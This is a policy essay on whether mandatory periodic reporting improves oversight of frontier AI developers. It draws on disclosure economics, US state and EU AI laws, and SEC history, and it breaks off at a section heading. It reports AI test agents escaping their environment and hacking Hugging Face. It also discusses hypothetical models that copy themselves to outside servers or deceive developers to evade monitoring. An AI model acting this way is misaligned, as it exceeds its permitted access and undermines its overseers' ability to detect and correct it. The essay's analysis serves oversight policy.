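# Does Mandatory Periodic Reporting to Regulators Improve Oversight of AI Developers?

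## What is periodic reporting, and how could it improve oversight?

Periodic reporting is a legal duty to send a regulator a report at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Listed companies file yearly and quarterly accounts, banks file regular returns on their loans and capital, and factories in many countries report each year what they release into air and water. In the last few years, several governments, including California's, have extended this duty to AI. Which companies must report usually depends on how much computing power they use. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models using more computation than a legal threshold, which in California is 10^26 operations.

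Developers also file reports that are triggered by events rather than a fixed schedule. An *incident report* is due within a set number of days after a defined event. A *release report* is due when a developer makes a new model available, and the system cards that companies publish at launch are a familiar example. Both leave gaps in what developers must report, as a case from July 2026 shows. AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models. OpenAI had not released one of the models behind the agents, so no release report was due for it. California, New York and Illinois require reports of a "critical safety incident", but most of the events on their shared list involve actual harm, and the only other entry requires a model to deceive its own developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic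 risk. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined each element of that definition and concluded that the laws arguably did not cover the breach. OpenAI described it in summary anyway. A periodic report would have been due regardless, though perhaps weeks later. Arnold and Llerena also cite an argument from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, that a fixed schedule removes the temptation to rush a risk assessment in the days before a launch.

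Reports also differ in who sees them. A published report reaches researchers, journalists, investors and rivals as well as officials, so many people can catch an error in it, but the developer has to leave out trade secrets and anything that would help an attacker. A private report can include both, but oversight then depends heavily on the office that receives it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that details of how companies build and deploy their models, including training runs still in progress, would go to government alone. Safety test results, near misses and descriptions of safeguards would also go to independent experts and to developers who contribute reports of their own.

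### Why officials know less, and why firms may not tell them

Developers know more than officials because they build the models and use them first. A frontier developer can see test results during training, and it can use a model inside the company (*internal use*) before anyone outside has tried it. Arnold and Llerena expect models in internal use to usually be more capable than those on sale. That gap may grow if developers use the internal models to speed up their own research. Some internal models will also run with fewer safeguards, since testers switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do. Officials have already misjudged the field from outside. Kolt and colleagues point out that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not address foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots.

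A gap in knowledge does not by itself justify a legal duty. Economists have an argument, usually called unravelling, that firms will close the gap voluntarily. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the exact number and may be vague about it but may not lie. If the seller says "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. By the same reasoning, the buyer takes silence to mean that the box is empty. The seller foresees this and states the true number.

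*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith's Stanford teaching notes, illustrates the logic with student grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0 and only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by revealing their grades. Once they do, the silent average drops to 2.45, which leads the next group to reveal theirs, and so on down to the worst student.

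Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, stated the argument in a general form he called a persuasion game, with a regulated firm facing a regulator as one example. The regulator assumes the worst about anything the firm leaves out, so the firm does best by disclosing everything. If frontier AI worked this way, an official could treat every safety result a developer left out as a bad one, and a reporting law would add nothing. Grossman drew that conclusion for cases where disclosure is free, but warned that the result fails when disclosure is costly and urged "extreme caution" about the policy advice.

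Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when disclosure has a fixed cost, only firms whose news is good enough to outweigh that cost will disclose it. On the grade scale, if revealing an average takes 0.3 points off it, everyone below 2.6 keeps quiet. The silent students then average 2.3, which is also what a student with 2.6 would end up with after disclosing. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson 2001) reports that the higher the cost, the better the news has to be before a firm releases it. Firms release more precise information more readily, because withholding it does them more damage. An AI developer's disclosure costs include lost trade secrets and, as Arnold and Llerena note, the extra scrutiny that falls on companies that volunteer information while less cooperative ones escape it.

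Unravelling also fails when outsiders cannot tell whether the firm knows anything. Smith's notes take this explanation from Dye (1985), *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, which asked why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt the firm's earnings. In the grade example, if one student in five does not know his average and cannot prove that he doesn't, a student who stays silent may simply have nothing to report. If the students who don't know have a mean of 3.0, Smith's formula gives a cut-off of about 2.62, so nearly a third of the students who do know their grades can hide among those who don't. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes the same effect for a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive.

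This second failure looks like the more serious one for AI. Much of what an official wants to know comes from *capability evaluations*, which test what a model can do, especially in dangerous fields such as cyberattack or biology. A developer that reports nothing about biology may have found something alarming, found nothing clear, or never looked. Unlike the students, the developer has some control over what it knows, because it decides which tests to run. The law therefore has to require the tests if officials are to get the results. Arnold and Llerena argue that if a duty applies only to risk assessments, and the law sets no minimum for those assessments, the company has a reason to skip them or do them badly.

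Unravelling can also fail because of the audience. Buyers of apples know to ask how many are in the box, but buyers of other products may not know what to ask. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist with some customers who do not suspect that the product might harm them, and disclosure becomes less likely as the share of such customers grows. Grossman conceded in a footnote that a disclosure law seems useful where the buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask". Buyers can also punish silence by paying less, whereas the suspicions of an official who cannot refuse a licence or order an inspection have no consequences for the developer.

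Firms do sometimes volunteer bad news, as OpenAI did in its account of the July breach. Smith observes that managers often do so, and suggests that they want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit if they stay quiet. The case for a mandate still holds if developers disclose some bad news, as long as what they leave out tends to be the worst of it. Models with disclosure costs and models with uninformed firms both predict this pattern.

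### From a fact inside the company to a change in conduct

A legal duty deals with silence on paper. Before a report improves oversight, a fact has to survive five steps:

1. The duty covers the fact. If the law asks only about released models, a dangerous result from an internal one never enters the report.
2. The firm reports it truthfully, which includes not burying it.
3. The regulator reads it, and has staff who can tell what it means.
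4. The regulator decides differently: orders an inspection, asks for another test, or drops an inquiry it would otherwise have opened.
5. The developer's conduct changes.

Losses compound across the steps. If each of five steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, about a third of the facts would get through.

More reporting does not always improve oversight. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only a few of the many facts a salesman has, and found that the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A regulator with only a handful of analysts is in a similar position if the developer can choose what to report. Grossman worried that under a broad duty to disclose anything material, firms would protect themselves from lawsuits by disclosing so much, some of it irrelevant, that readers could no longer tell a good firm from a bad one by its filing.

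Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient needs enough security to protect the information, the technical skill to draw conclusions from it, the legal authority and resources to respond, and enough independence to do so impartially. A private report to an office without these traits leads to no further action. Arnold and Llerena write, "Information is only as valuable as the actions it informs." They find it odd that some state laws restrict the sharing of what companies report about internal use, since the federal government is more likely than the states to act on a threat to national security.

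A developer that must report every quarter how it tests its models may start testing them better before any official reads the report. Kolt and colleagues count this incentive among the main goals of reporting. It probably fades, though, if the company learns that nobody reads the reports.

### What a report is worth

A small calculation shows how much the middle steps matter. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer's safeguards are failing. An inspection costs 1 unit and averts a loss of 5 units if they are. Without a report, inspecting would cost 1 unit to avert an expected loss of 0.5 units, so the regulator does not inspect, and its expected loss is 0.5 units.

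Suppose the regulator also receives a report that flags 80% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of sound cases. Out of 1,000 cases, 100 involve failing safeguards and 900 do not, so the report raises 80 correct flags and 90 false ones. A flagged case therefore has a 47% chance of involving a failure, which makes an inspection worth its cost. The regulator spends 170 on 170 inspections and loses 5 on each of the 20 failures the report missed, or 100 in all. The total is 270, or 0.27 per case, compared with 0.5 without the report, so the report is worth 0.23 per case.

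Suppose next that the developer learns to make the report look better without improving what it measures, as firms in other industries have done. The report now flags only 20% of failures. The same 1,000 situations produce 20 correct flags and 90 false ones, so a flag means an 18% chance of failure. Inspecting after a flag prevents an average loss of 0.91 but costs 1, so it is no longer worthwhile. The regulator again loses 0.5, and the report is worth nothing, even though a flag still carries some information. With these numbers, the report is worthless if it catches fewer than 22.5% of failures.

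If the regulator doesn't know about the gaming, the outcome is slightly worse than with no report at all. The regulator keeps inspecting every flagged case and loses 0.51. It also underestimates the risk in unflagged cases, believing the chance of failure is 2.4% when it is actually 9%.

If an inspection averted a loss of 50 instead of 5, the report would add nothing, because the regulator should inspect every developer anyway. Even an unflagged case under honest reporting would carry an expected loss of 1.2. Reports are most valuable to a regulator that is unsure whether to inspect and has the power to do so. Without that power, even an honest report has no value.

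### What would show an improvement

A count of reports filed would show only that firms complied. *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation* (Leuz and Wysocki, 2015) reviewed the research on company accounts and called for evidence along the whole "causal path", from the rule to what firms disclose and then to the effects of that disclosure. It found such evidence "still relatively rare", even though researchers had studied mandatory accounts for decades. Most studies go directly from the rule to the outcome. One difficulty is that researchers can hardly measure the quality of reporting separately from what is being reported. The same problem applies to AI. If a developer's filings list twice as many safety failures after a law takes effect, its models may have become worse, its staff may have started looking harder, or the law may have led the company to disclose failures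 it used to keep to itself.

A reporting law's effect can be estimated by comparing the firms it covers with similar firms, or similar periods, without the duty. Suppose serious safeguard failures fall from ten a year to six at firms under the law, and from ten to eight at comparable firms outside it. The law then accounts for about two of the four failures avoided, provided that failures in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount and that someone other than the firms counted them. This comparison is hard to make in frontier AI. There are few developers, and the legal thresholds pick out the largest, so those left outside are not very similar. Models also change so fast that last year is a weak guide to what this year would have looked like without the law. Older industries offer better comparisons because reporting duties there applied to many firms, but not to all of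 them at once.

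## What must AI developers report today?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require large AI developers to report on catastrophic risk. California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's starts on January 1, 2027, and Illinois is phasing in its law over 2027 and 2028. The EU's duties for developers of the most powerful models began in August 2025. The United States has no federal equivalent, although the Commerce Department proposed a quarterly report in 2024 and members of Congress have since introduced bills.

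The three state laws share most of their wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53, came first. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, repeat its main definitions almost word for word. All three use the same computing threshold and require the periodic report only from a *large frontier developer*, meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

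| Law | Periodic report on risk | Incident report | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Summary of internal-use risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer names | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same, but the state must agree to any other schedule | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
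| Illinois, SB 315 | Same, with some role for the state in agreeing changes | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Emergency management agency; incident reports also go to the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Updated model report at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office of the European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

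### A summary with no required contents

California's periodic report is "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of the developer's frontier models. SB 53 says nothing more about what goes in it. The summary need not:

- name the models or say what staff use them for
- describe the tests or give their results
- list the safeguards, or the occasions when a safeguard failed
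- say who carried out the assessment, or whether anyone outside the company checked it
- mention training runs in progress

SB 53 is much more specific about release reports, which it calls transparency reports, than about the quarterly filing. Transparency reports must include seven items, including the languages a model supports. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company could arguably meet the quarterly requirement with one sentence stating that it assessed the risk from internal use and found it acceptable. The state's web page for submitting reports, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, repeats the statute's sentence on the quarterly filing and gives no further guidance on what to include.

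The word "any" also matters, because on a literal reading a developer that made no assessment has nothing to summarise. Each large developer must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a document that sets out how it handles catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. This is an indirect safeguard, since a developer that promised quarterly assessments in its framework and skipped one would break the law. But the developer writes the framework and chooses how often to promise an assessment, so the law still sets no minimum, the weakness that Arnold and Llerena identified.

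The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the report further. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
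- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

If a developer expected an internal agent to be capable of causing at most $900 million of damage in one cyberattack, it could leave that risk out of its report. It could also leave out the risk of a hundred smaller attacks that add up to several billion dollars, because each is a separate incident. A fall in share prices doesn't count as damage.

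California also lets a developer replace the three-month schedule with "another reasonable schedule" by telling the state in writing. The statute does not specify whether a yearly schedule would be reasonable, and the state can oppose one only by arguing in court that it isn't. In New York, the office must agree to the alternative. The Illinois text is less clear. It refers to a schedule that the developer specifies and communicates "with written updates, as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency", which could mean that the agency approves the schedule or only the updates.

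New York's summary is initially as bare as California's, but it may become more detailed. The New York State Senate's text lets the new office write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The only regulations SB 53 mentions for California's emergency office concern which federal rules can substitute for the state's incident reports.

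Illinois considered a much more open system. A bill introduced in February 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2025), would have made developers publish a risk assessment with specified contents at least every 90 days. The state instead enacted SB 315, which makes the quarterly summary confidential. It was signed on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). SB 315 also requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, and the audit covers the section of the law that contains the quarterly summary.

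The Illinois General Assembly set January 1, 2028 as the start date for the frontier AI framework but set no separate date for the quarterly summary, which presumably starts with the rest of the act in January 2027. Illinois would then receive summaries of risk assessments for a year before requiring a framework that explains how developers make them. The gap matters little in practice because California already requires the framework from the same companies.

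### Who may read it, and who must

All three states exempt the summaries from public records requests and restrict access inside the government. California and Illinois limit access to staff with "a specific need to know". New York's slightly looser wording refers to personnel "authorized to know the information". New York's exemption also seems to cite the wrong section. It covers internal-use reports made under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. The law separately requires the office to set up a confidential channel for the summaries, so a court would probably protect them anyway.

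The states differ on whether officials can share a summary with other government bodies. New York's office may share both summaries and incident reports, and it must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. California and Illinois explicitly allow officials to share incident reports but don't address sharing summaries. If a summary described a model that could help design a biological weapon, a California official would have clear authority to keep the summary safe but not to send it to a federal agency.

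None of the state laws requires anyone to read the summaries. Under California's law, the emergency office "shall review" incident reports from frontier developers, and the New York and Illinois laws use the same phrase. The laws have no matching sentence for the quarterly summaries. The yearly report that California's emergency office must send to the legislature from January 2027 covers incidents, in anonymous, aggregated form, but not the summaries. New York's yearly report begins in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. In both states, the office can include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it may discuss the summaries but doesn't have to.

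New York and Illinois also require a second periodic filing, a *disclosure statement*, which developers renew every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. It names the company, its offices, its main owners and three contacts. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement, and it must pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. This is the only filing a company needs in order to operate, and it contains no information about safety, but it gives officials a named person to question and a source of money for staff.

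### What counts as a critical safety incident

The incident duty applies to all frontier developers, whatever their revenue. The three states use the same four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that make the model work), modifies them or copies them out, and somebody dies or is physically hurt because of it.
2. A catastrophic risk comes to pass and does harm. Given the definition above, this seems to require more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage.
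3. "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury."
4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer has in place. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights of a leading model, the developer must file an incident report only if the theft leads to someone's injury or death. If a model copies itself onto an outside server and runs there for a week before staff shut it down, and nobody is hurt, only the fourth category could apply. Even then, the model must have deceived the developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. A model hiding its actions from a monitoring system during ordinary coding work may be reportable, but not if it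 does so in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

California's legislators considered property damage when they wrote the same act's protections for employees who work on critical safety incidents. The definition of an incident used for those protections includes stolen weights that cause "damage to, or loss of, property", but the definition used for reporting omits those words.

The deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If a company has strong grounds for suspicion on March 1 and confirms the incident on March 20, its New York report is due by March 4, but it could argue that its California report is not due until April 4. All three states require developers to notify a suitable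 authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The report can be brief, giving the date, the reason the event qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. California, New York, and Illinois also include a question on their reporting forms about whether internal use was involved. None of the states requires the developer to explain the cause or what it has changed. If more facts emerge, the developer "may" amend its report.

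A developer can also replace its state incident report with a federal one if the state has designated a federal rule that is at least as strict. In California and New York, this applies only to incident reporting, so the developer would still have to file the quarterly summary. In Illinois, it can apply to the whole act, but the federal rule would then also have to require independent audits.

### Penalties

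Only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties, and only large frontier developers face them. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law, but the penalty clauses don't apply to it. Violations by large developers include failing to send a required document, failing to report an incident and breaching their own framework. All three laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

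California's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. New York's original RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million after that, and required developers to review their safety protocols every year, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The governor signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the final version became law on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment cut the penalties by 90%. It also replaced a test based on computing with the $500 million revenue test, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes as narrowing the group of large developers.

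### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) imposes its strictest model rules on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The Commission can therefore learn of a model while it is still in training, which none of the three state laws makes possible.

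The act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it doesn't set a timetable for recurring reports. The timetable is in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the act, and those that don't must show compliance another way. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

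Under the code, a developer sends the Commission's AI Office a *model report* around the time it puts a model on the market. The requirements are far more detailed than those for any American summary. The report must explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that judgement. It must also describe the evaluations and safeguards, and include random samples of test inputs and outputs so that officials can interpret the scores themselves.

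The developer must update the report when it has reason to think its case for safety no longer holds. For its most capable models on the market, it must also update the report at least every six months. This requirement is only loosely periodic, because no six-monthly update is due if the model's capabilities and uses haven't changed, or if the developer will release a more capable model within a month. A company that replaces its best model several times a year may rarely reach the six-month mark. It would then report when it releases models, and would not have to write a separate model report for a powerful model it kept for internal use.

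The European definition of a serious incident is broader than the American one. It includes a single death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the code, developers have two days to file an initial report on disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harms. The five-day deadline applies to stolen model weights even if nobody is hurt. Further reports are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days after that.

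Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also respond to an alarming report by demanding documents, running its own evaluation of the model, or ordering the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The three state laws provide mainly for lawsuits over failures to comply.

### The federal quarterly rule that never took effect

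The US federal government nearly required periodic reports before any state did. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to collect information regularly from developers of the most powerful models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industries important to national defence. In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to set up this reporting.

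The rule would have covered anyone in the United States who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or who owned or built a very large computing cluster. Every quarter, they would have told the bureau about any such activity under way or planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions about training, who owned the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of tests in which staff try to make a model do harm. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies would exceed the thresholds.

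This design had two features that the state laws lack. Officials would have known about a large training run before it started. A company that had once reported would also have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing new to report. Under SB 53, an official who hears nothing from a developer cannot easily tell whether it made no assessment, chose a longer schedule or forgot.

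President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The comment period on the rule had closed the previous October, but the department never issued a final version. Because the proposal never took effect, it provides no evidence about whether quarterly reporting works.

### Bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the main federal proposals on June 4, 2026, in a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte's office invited comments on the draft before its formal introduction (*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would impose transparency duties, require incident reports, and restrict state AI laws for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Federal reporting might then replace the state systems described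 above.

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has a short list of critical safety incidents: unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". None of these requires an injury. The last is so broad that it could include a user tricking a chatbot into ignoring a safety rule, which would give a regulator a very large number of reports to read.

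On July 23 the two representatives and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill based on the same work, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It returns to the states' four categories but no longer requires that stolen weights or a loss of control cause death or injury. A developer would have to report the theft in the earlier example within 72 hours. The July breach of Hugging Face, which the state laws arguably missed, would more plausibly count as a loss of control, although the bill doesn't define the phrase.

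The bill would also require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to agree before a developer could submit its summaries less often than quarterly. The summary would cover "an assessment" of risk from internal use, where California's covers "any assessment", so it would be harder for a developer to argue that it has nothing to report if it made no assessment. The Under Secretary could prescribe the format of submissions and would have to review every report from a developer, including the summaries. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the summaries too.

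The bill would reach some companies that state laws don't cover. A developer would count as large if, over the previous 36 months, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A well-funded laboratory could meet that test with revenue far below $500 million a year. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period would also need a licensed outside body to assess them, with a report to the government at least every six months.

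Each day of a violation would carry a separate penalty of up to $1 million. A summary that arrived 90 days late could cost $90 million, compared with $1 million in California. But the bill restricts false statements less than the state laws do. Its ban covers only statements in release reports that the developer knows to be wrong. For false statements in the quarterly summary, the government would have to rely on the general federal law against knowingly lying to an agency. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

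Anthropic has its own draft, and Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed quarterly certifications under penalty of perjury. A person who signed a false certification could face criminal prosecution, whereas the state laws penalize the company.

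## Did mandatory company reports inform outsiders better?

The AI laws are too new to have a track record, but compulsory company accounts have one going back to the 1930s. After the crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which requires a company to register new shares and describe itself to buyers before the sale, much as a release report describes a model at launch. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and required companies listed on stock exchanges to file periodic reports. Economists have argued about both laws for more than sixty years. Early studies found little benefit, but later ones with better comparisons mostly found that outsiders did learn more, at a cost that many small firms would not pay.

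### The dispute over the first laws

Stigler (1964), in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets*, tested whether the SEC's rules helped investors, which he complained the agency's supporters had never done. He tracked the prices of large new issues of industrial shares from 1923–28, before the 1933 law, and from 1949–55, after it, for up to five years. He measured each price against the market average to account for general booms and slumps.

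Buyers did badly in both periods. A year after issue, money put into the average new common stock was worth about 82% of what it would have been worth in the market as a whole, in both the 1920s and the 1950s. After three years it was worth 56% in the 1920s and 73% in the 1950s. The gap between the two decades was statistically significant after three and four years, but not after one, two or five. Stigler attributed much of the gap to the issues of 1928, which made up a third of his 1920s sample and were soon followed by the Depression. He concluded that registration "had no important effect on the quality of new securities sold to the public". He also thought that registering could cost as much as 5% of an issue's value, though he had no good data on this. Jackson (2024) describes the article as a turning point in academic views of the SEC.

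Average returns are a poor measure of whether buyers knew more. Suppose one new company is worth $50 a share and another $150. If buyers cannot tell them apart, they pay $100 for each, then lose 50% on one and gain 50% on the other. With an honest description of both companies, they pay $50 and $150 and break even on each. The average return is zero in both cases, so a test of average returns would show no effect from the description. The effect would appear in the spread of returns, which falls from 50% either way to zero.

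Stigler's own figures show that the spread of price ratios one year after issue narrowed, from a standard deviation of 44 points in the 1920s to 24 in the later period. *The SEC Through a Glass Darkly*, Friend and Herman's reply that same year, counted the lower risk as a benefit to investors. Stigler's explanation was that the law had kept young companies out of the market. In a count of common stock issues, 38 of 53 in 1923–27 came from companies less than three years old, compared with 6 of 26 in 1949–54. His data cannot settle the matter, because fewer risky companies and better-informed buyers would both narrow the spread. The comparison also spans twenty years that included a depression and a world war, so it cannot separate the law's effect from everything else that changed.

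An essay in ProMarket also defends the law, arguing that neither state laws nor the stock exchanges had secured adequate disclosure before Congress acted, and that the public would have less confidence in the markets without compulsory disclosure. That may be right, but it doesn't show how much more shareholders knew in 1936 than in 1932.

Benston's *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973) examined periodic reports. It compared large listed companies that had published their sales figures before the 1934 Act with those that had not. If the Act gave investors useful information, share prices in the second group should have responded more, but Benston found no measurable effect on them. This design is better than Stigler's because it compares the two groups over the same years. However, companies that already published their sales also came under a new regulator and faced new penalties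 for misleading investors, so Benston's method would miss any benefit that the Act brought equally to both groups.

As late as 2003, the Council of Economic Advisers described the effect of the SEC's rules on the quality of information as a subject of debate. Earlier studies had mostly measured returns over long periods, when much other news also moves prices. In *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings*, Binz and Graham studied the 1934 Act more directly by measuring how much share prices moved in the few days around an earnings announcement. If investors already know what a report contains, or don't believe it, the price should hardly move when the report comes out. Binz and Graham found that earnings announcements became more informative after the Act, and that the increase was larger among the firms the law should have affected most.

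This looks like better evidence than either of the older tests, but it can't separate the effect of mandatory reports from that of stronger enforcement, because the Act introduced both together. *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020), a summary of the research, credits the improvement to both.

### Firms that had to start reporting later

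For thirty years the duty to file periodic reports applied mainly to companies listed on stock exchanges. Companies whose shares traded through dealers, or "over the counter", could avoid it. In 1964 Congress extended the duty to the larger of these companies. Researchers could then compare companies that came under the law with otherwise similar companies that saw no change, a comparison Stigler and Benston had lacked.

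*Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compared the newly covered companies with companies on the New York and American exchanges that had already been reporting and were similar in size and in the ratio of accounting value to market value. From when the law was first proposed until it took effect, the most affected over-the-counter companies returned 11.5% to 22.1% more than their matches, depending on how the comparison was made. In the weeks around a company's announcement that it had begun to comply, its shares rose about 3.5% more than expected.

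Outsiders therefore got regular accounts from companies that had not been obliged to provide them, and investors paid more for the shares. Why they paid more is less clear. They might have valued the information, or they might have expected managers who had to explain themselves every year to waste less money, which is the explanation Greenstone and colleagues favour. Some of the gain could have come at the expense of insiders who had profited from knowing more than other shareholders, but it is impossible to tell from the study how much. The amendments also introduced rules on shareholder votes and insider trading, so periodic reporting was only one of the changes.

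The result is also hard to reconcile with the unravelling argument. If shareholders would pay 3.5% more for a company that reported, the company should have started reporting without a law. One possible explanation is that managers who benefited from secrecy did not want to end it. Another is that a company that reports voluntarily can stop when the news is worse. A legal duty makes the promise to keep reporting credible, which is an advantage of periodic reports over a single report at release.

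A harsher rule in 1999 showed a drawback of mandatory reporting. It required companies on the OTC Bulletin Board, a quotation service for shares too small for the main exchanges, to start filing with the SEC or leave. Companies that left could move to the Pink Sheets or the Grey Market, neither of which required registration with the SEC, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Twilight Zone* (2017).

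Bushee and Leuz (2005), in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, followed the companies in three groups:

- Many smaller companies left the Bulletin Board, because filing would have cost them too much. Outsiders learned nothing more about these companies, and their shareholders now held shares in a less visible market.
- Companies that began to file saw the *liquidity* of their shares improve, meaning that investors could trade them more easily and cheaply.
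- Companies that had been filing all along did nothing new, yet their share prices rose and their liquidity improved permanently.

Most of these studies look at liquidity because it is a rough measure of how much dealers fear being cheated. A dealer offers sellers a low price in case they know something bad about the company, and asks buyers for a high price in case they know something good. If everyone has the same accounts, the dealer can set the two prices closer together.

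The gain for the third group suggests that one company's report makes another's more useful. An investor can compare profit margins across ten companies that all file, but can do much less with a single filing. The reputation of the remaining companies may also have improved when those that refused to file left. Both effects are plausible, and the liquidity figures do not separate them. The gain for the second group is harder to interpret because those companies chose to stay, and the ones that expected to gain most from filing had the strongest reason to stay.

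The SEC made a similar change more recently. Starting September 28, 2021, it barred brokers from publishing price quotes for companies that did not make current information public. *When Disclosure Pays* (Bartlett and Honigsberg) studied more than 3,000 over-the-counter securities that lacked such information when the SEC announced the rule. About 800 of the issuers started to disclose. The rest, nearly three-quarters, gave up their public quotes. The average number of dealers making a market in the non-disclosing securities fell from nearly six to fewer than three, and the share of these securities with both a buying and a selling price fell from about 90% to under 15%.

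Companies that signalled they would comply gained 19.5% relative to the market over three days and 27% over six. Companies with no revenue and companies with growing losses also gained, which is hard to explain as investors learning good news from the accounts. Bartlett and Honigsberg treat the gain as a reward for committing to disclose, regardless of what the accounts contained. But these companies also kept their public quotes, and the alternative was a market that had almost stopped working. Part of the 27% must be relief at avoiding that. The same doubt applies to the Bulletin Board companies that stayed.

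Under both rules, a company that didn't report lost its place in the market, without the need for a lawsuit. Despite this strong sanction, most of the companies in the 2021 study still didn't report. New York attaches a similar condition to its disclosure statement but not to its quarterly risk summary.

### The same rules with different enforcement

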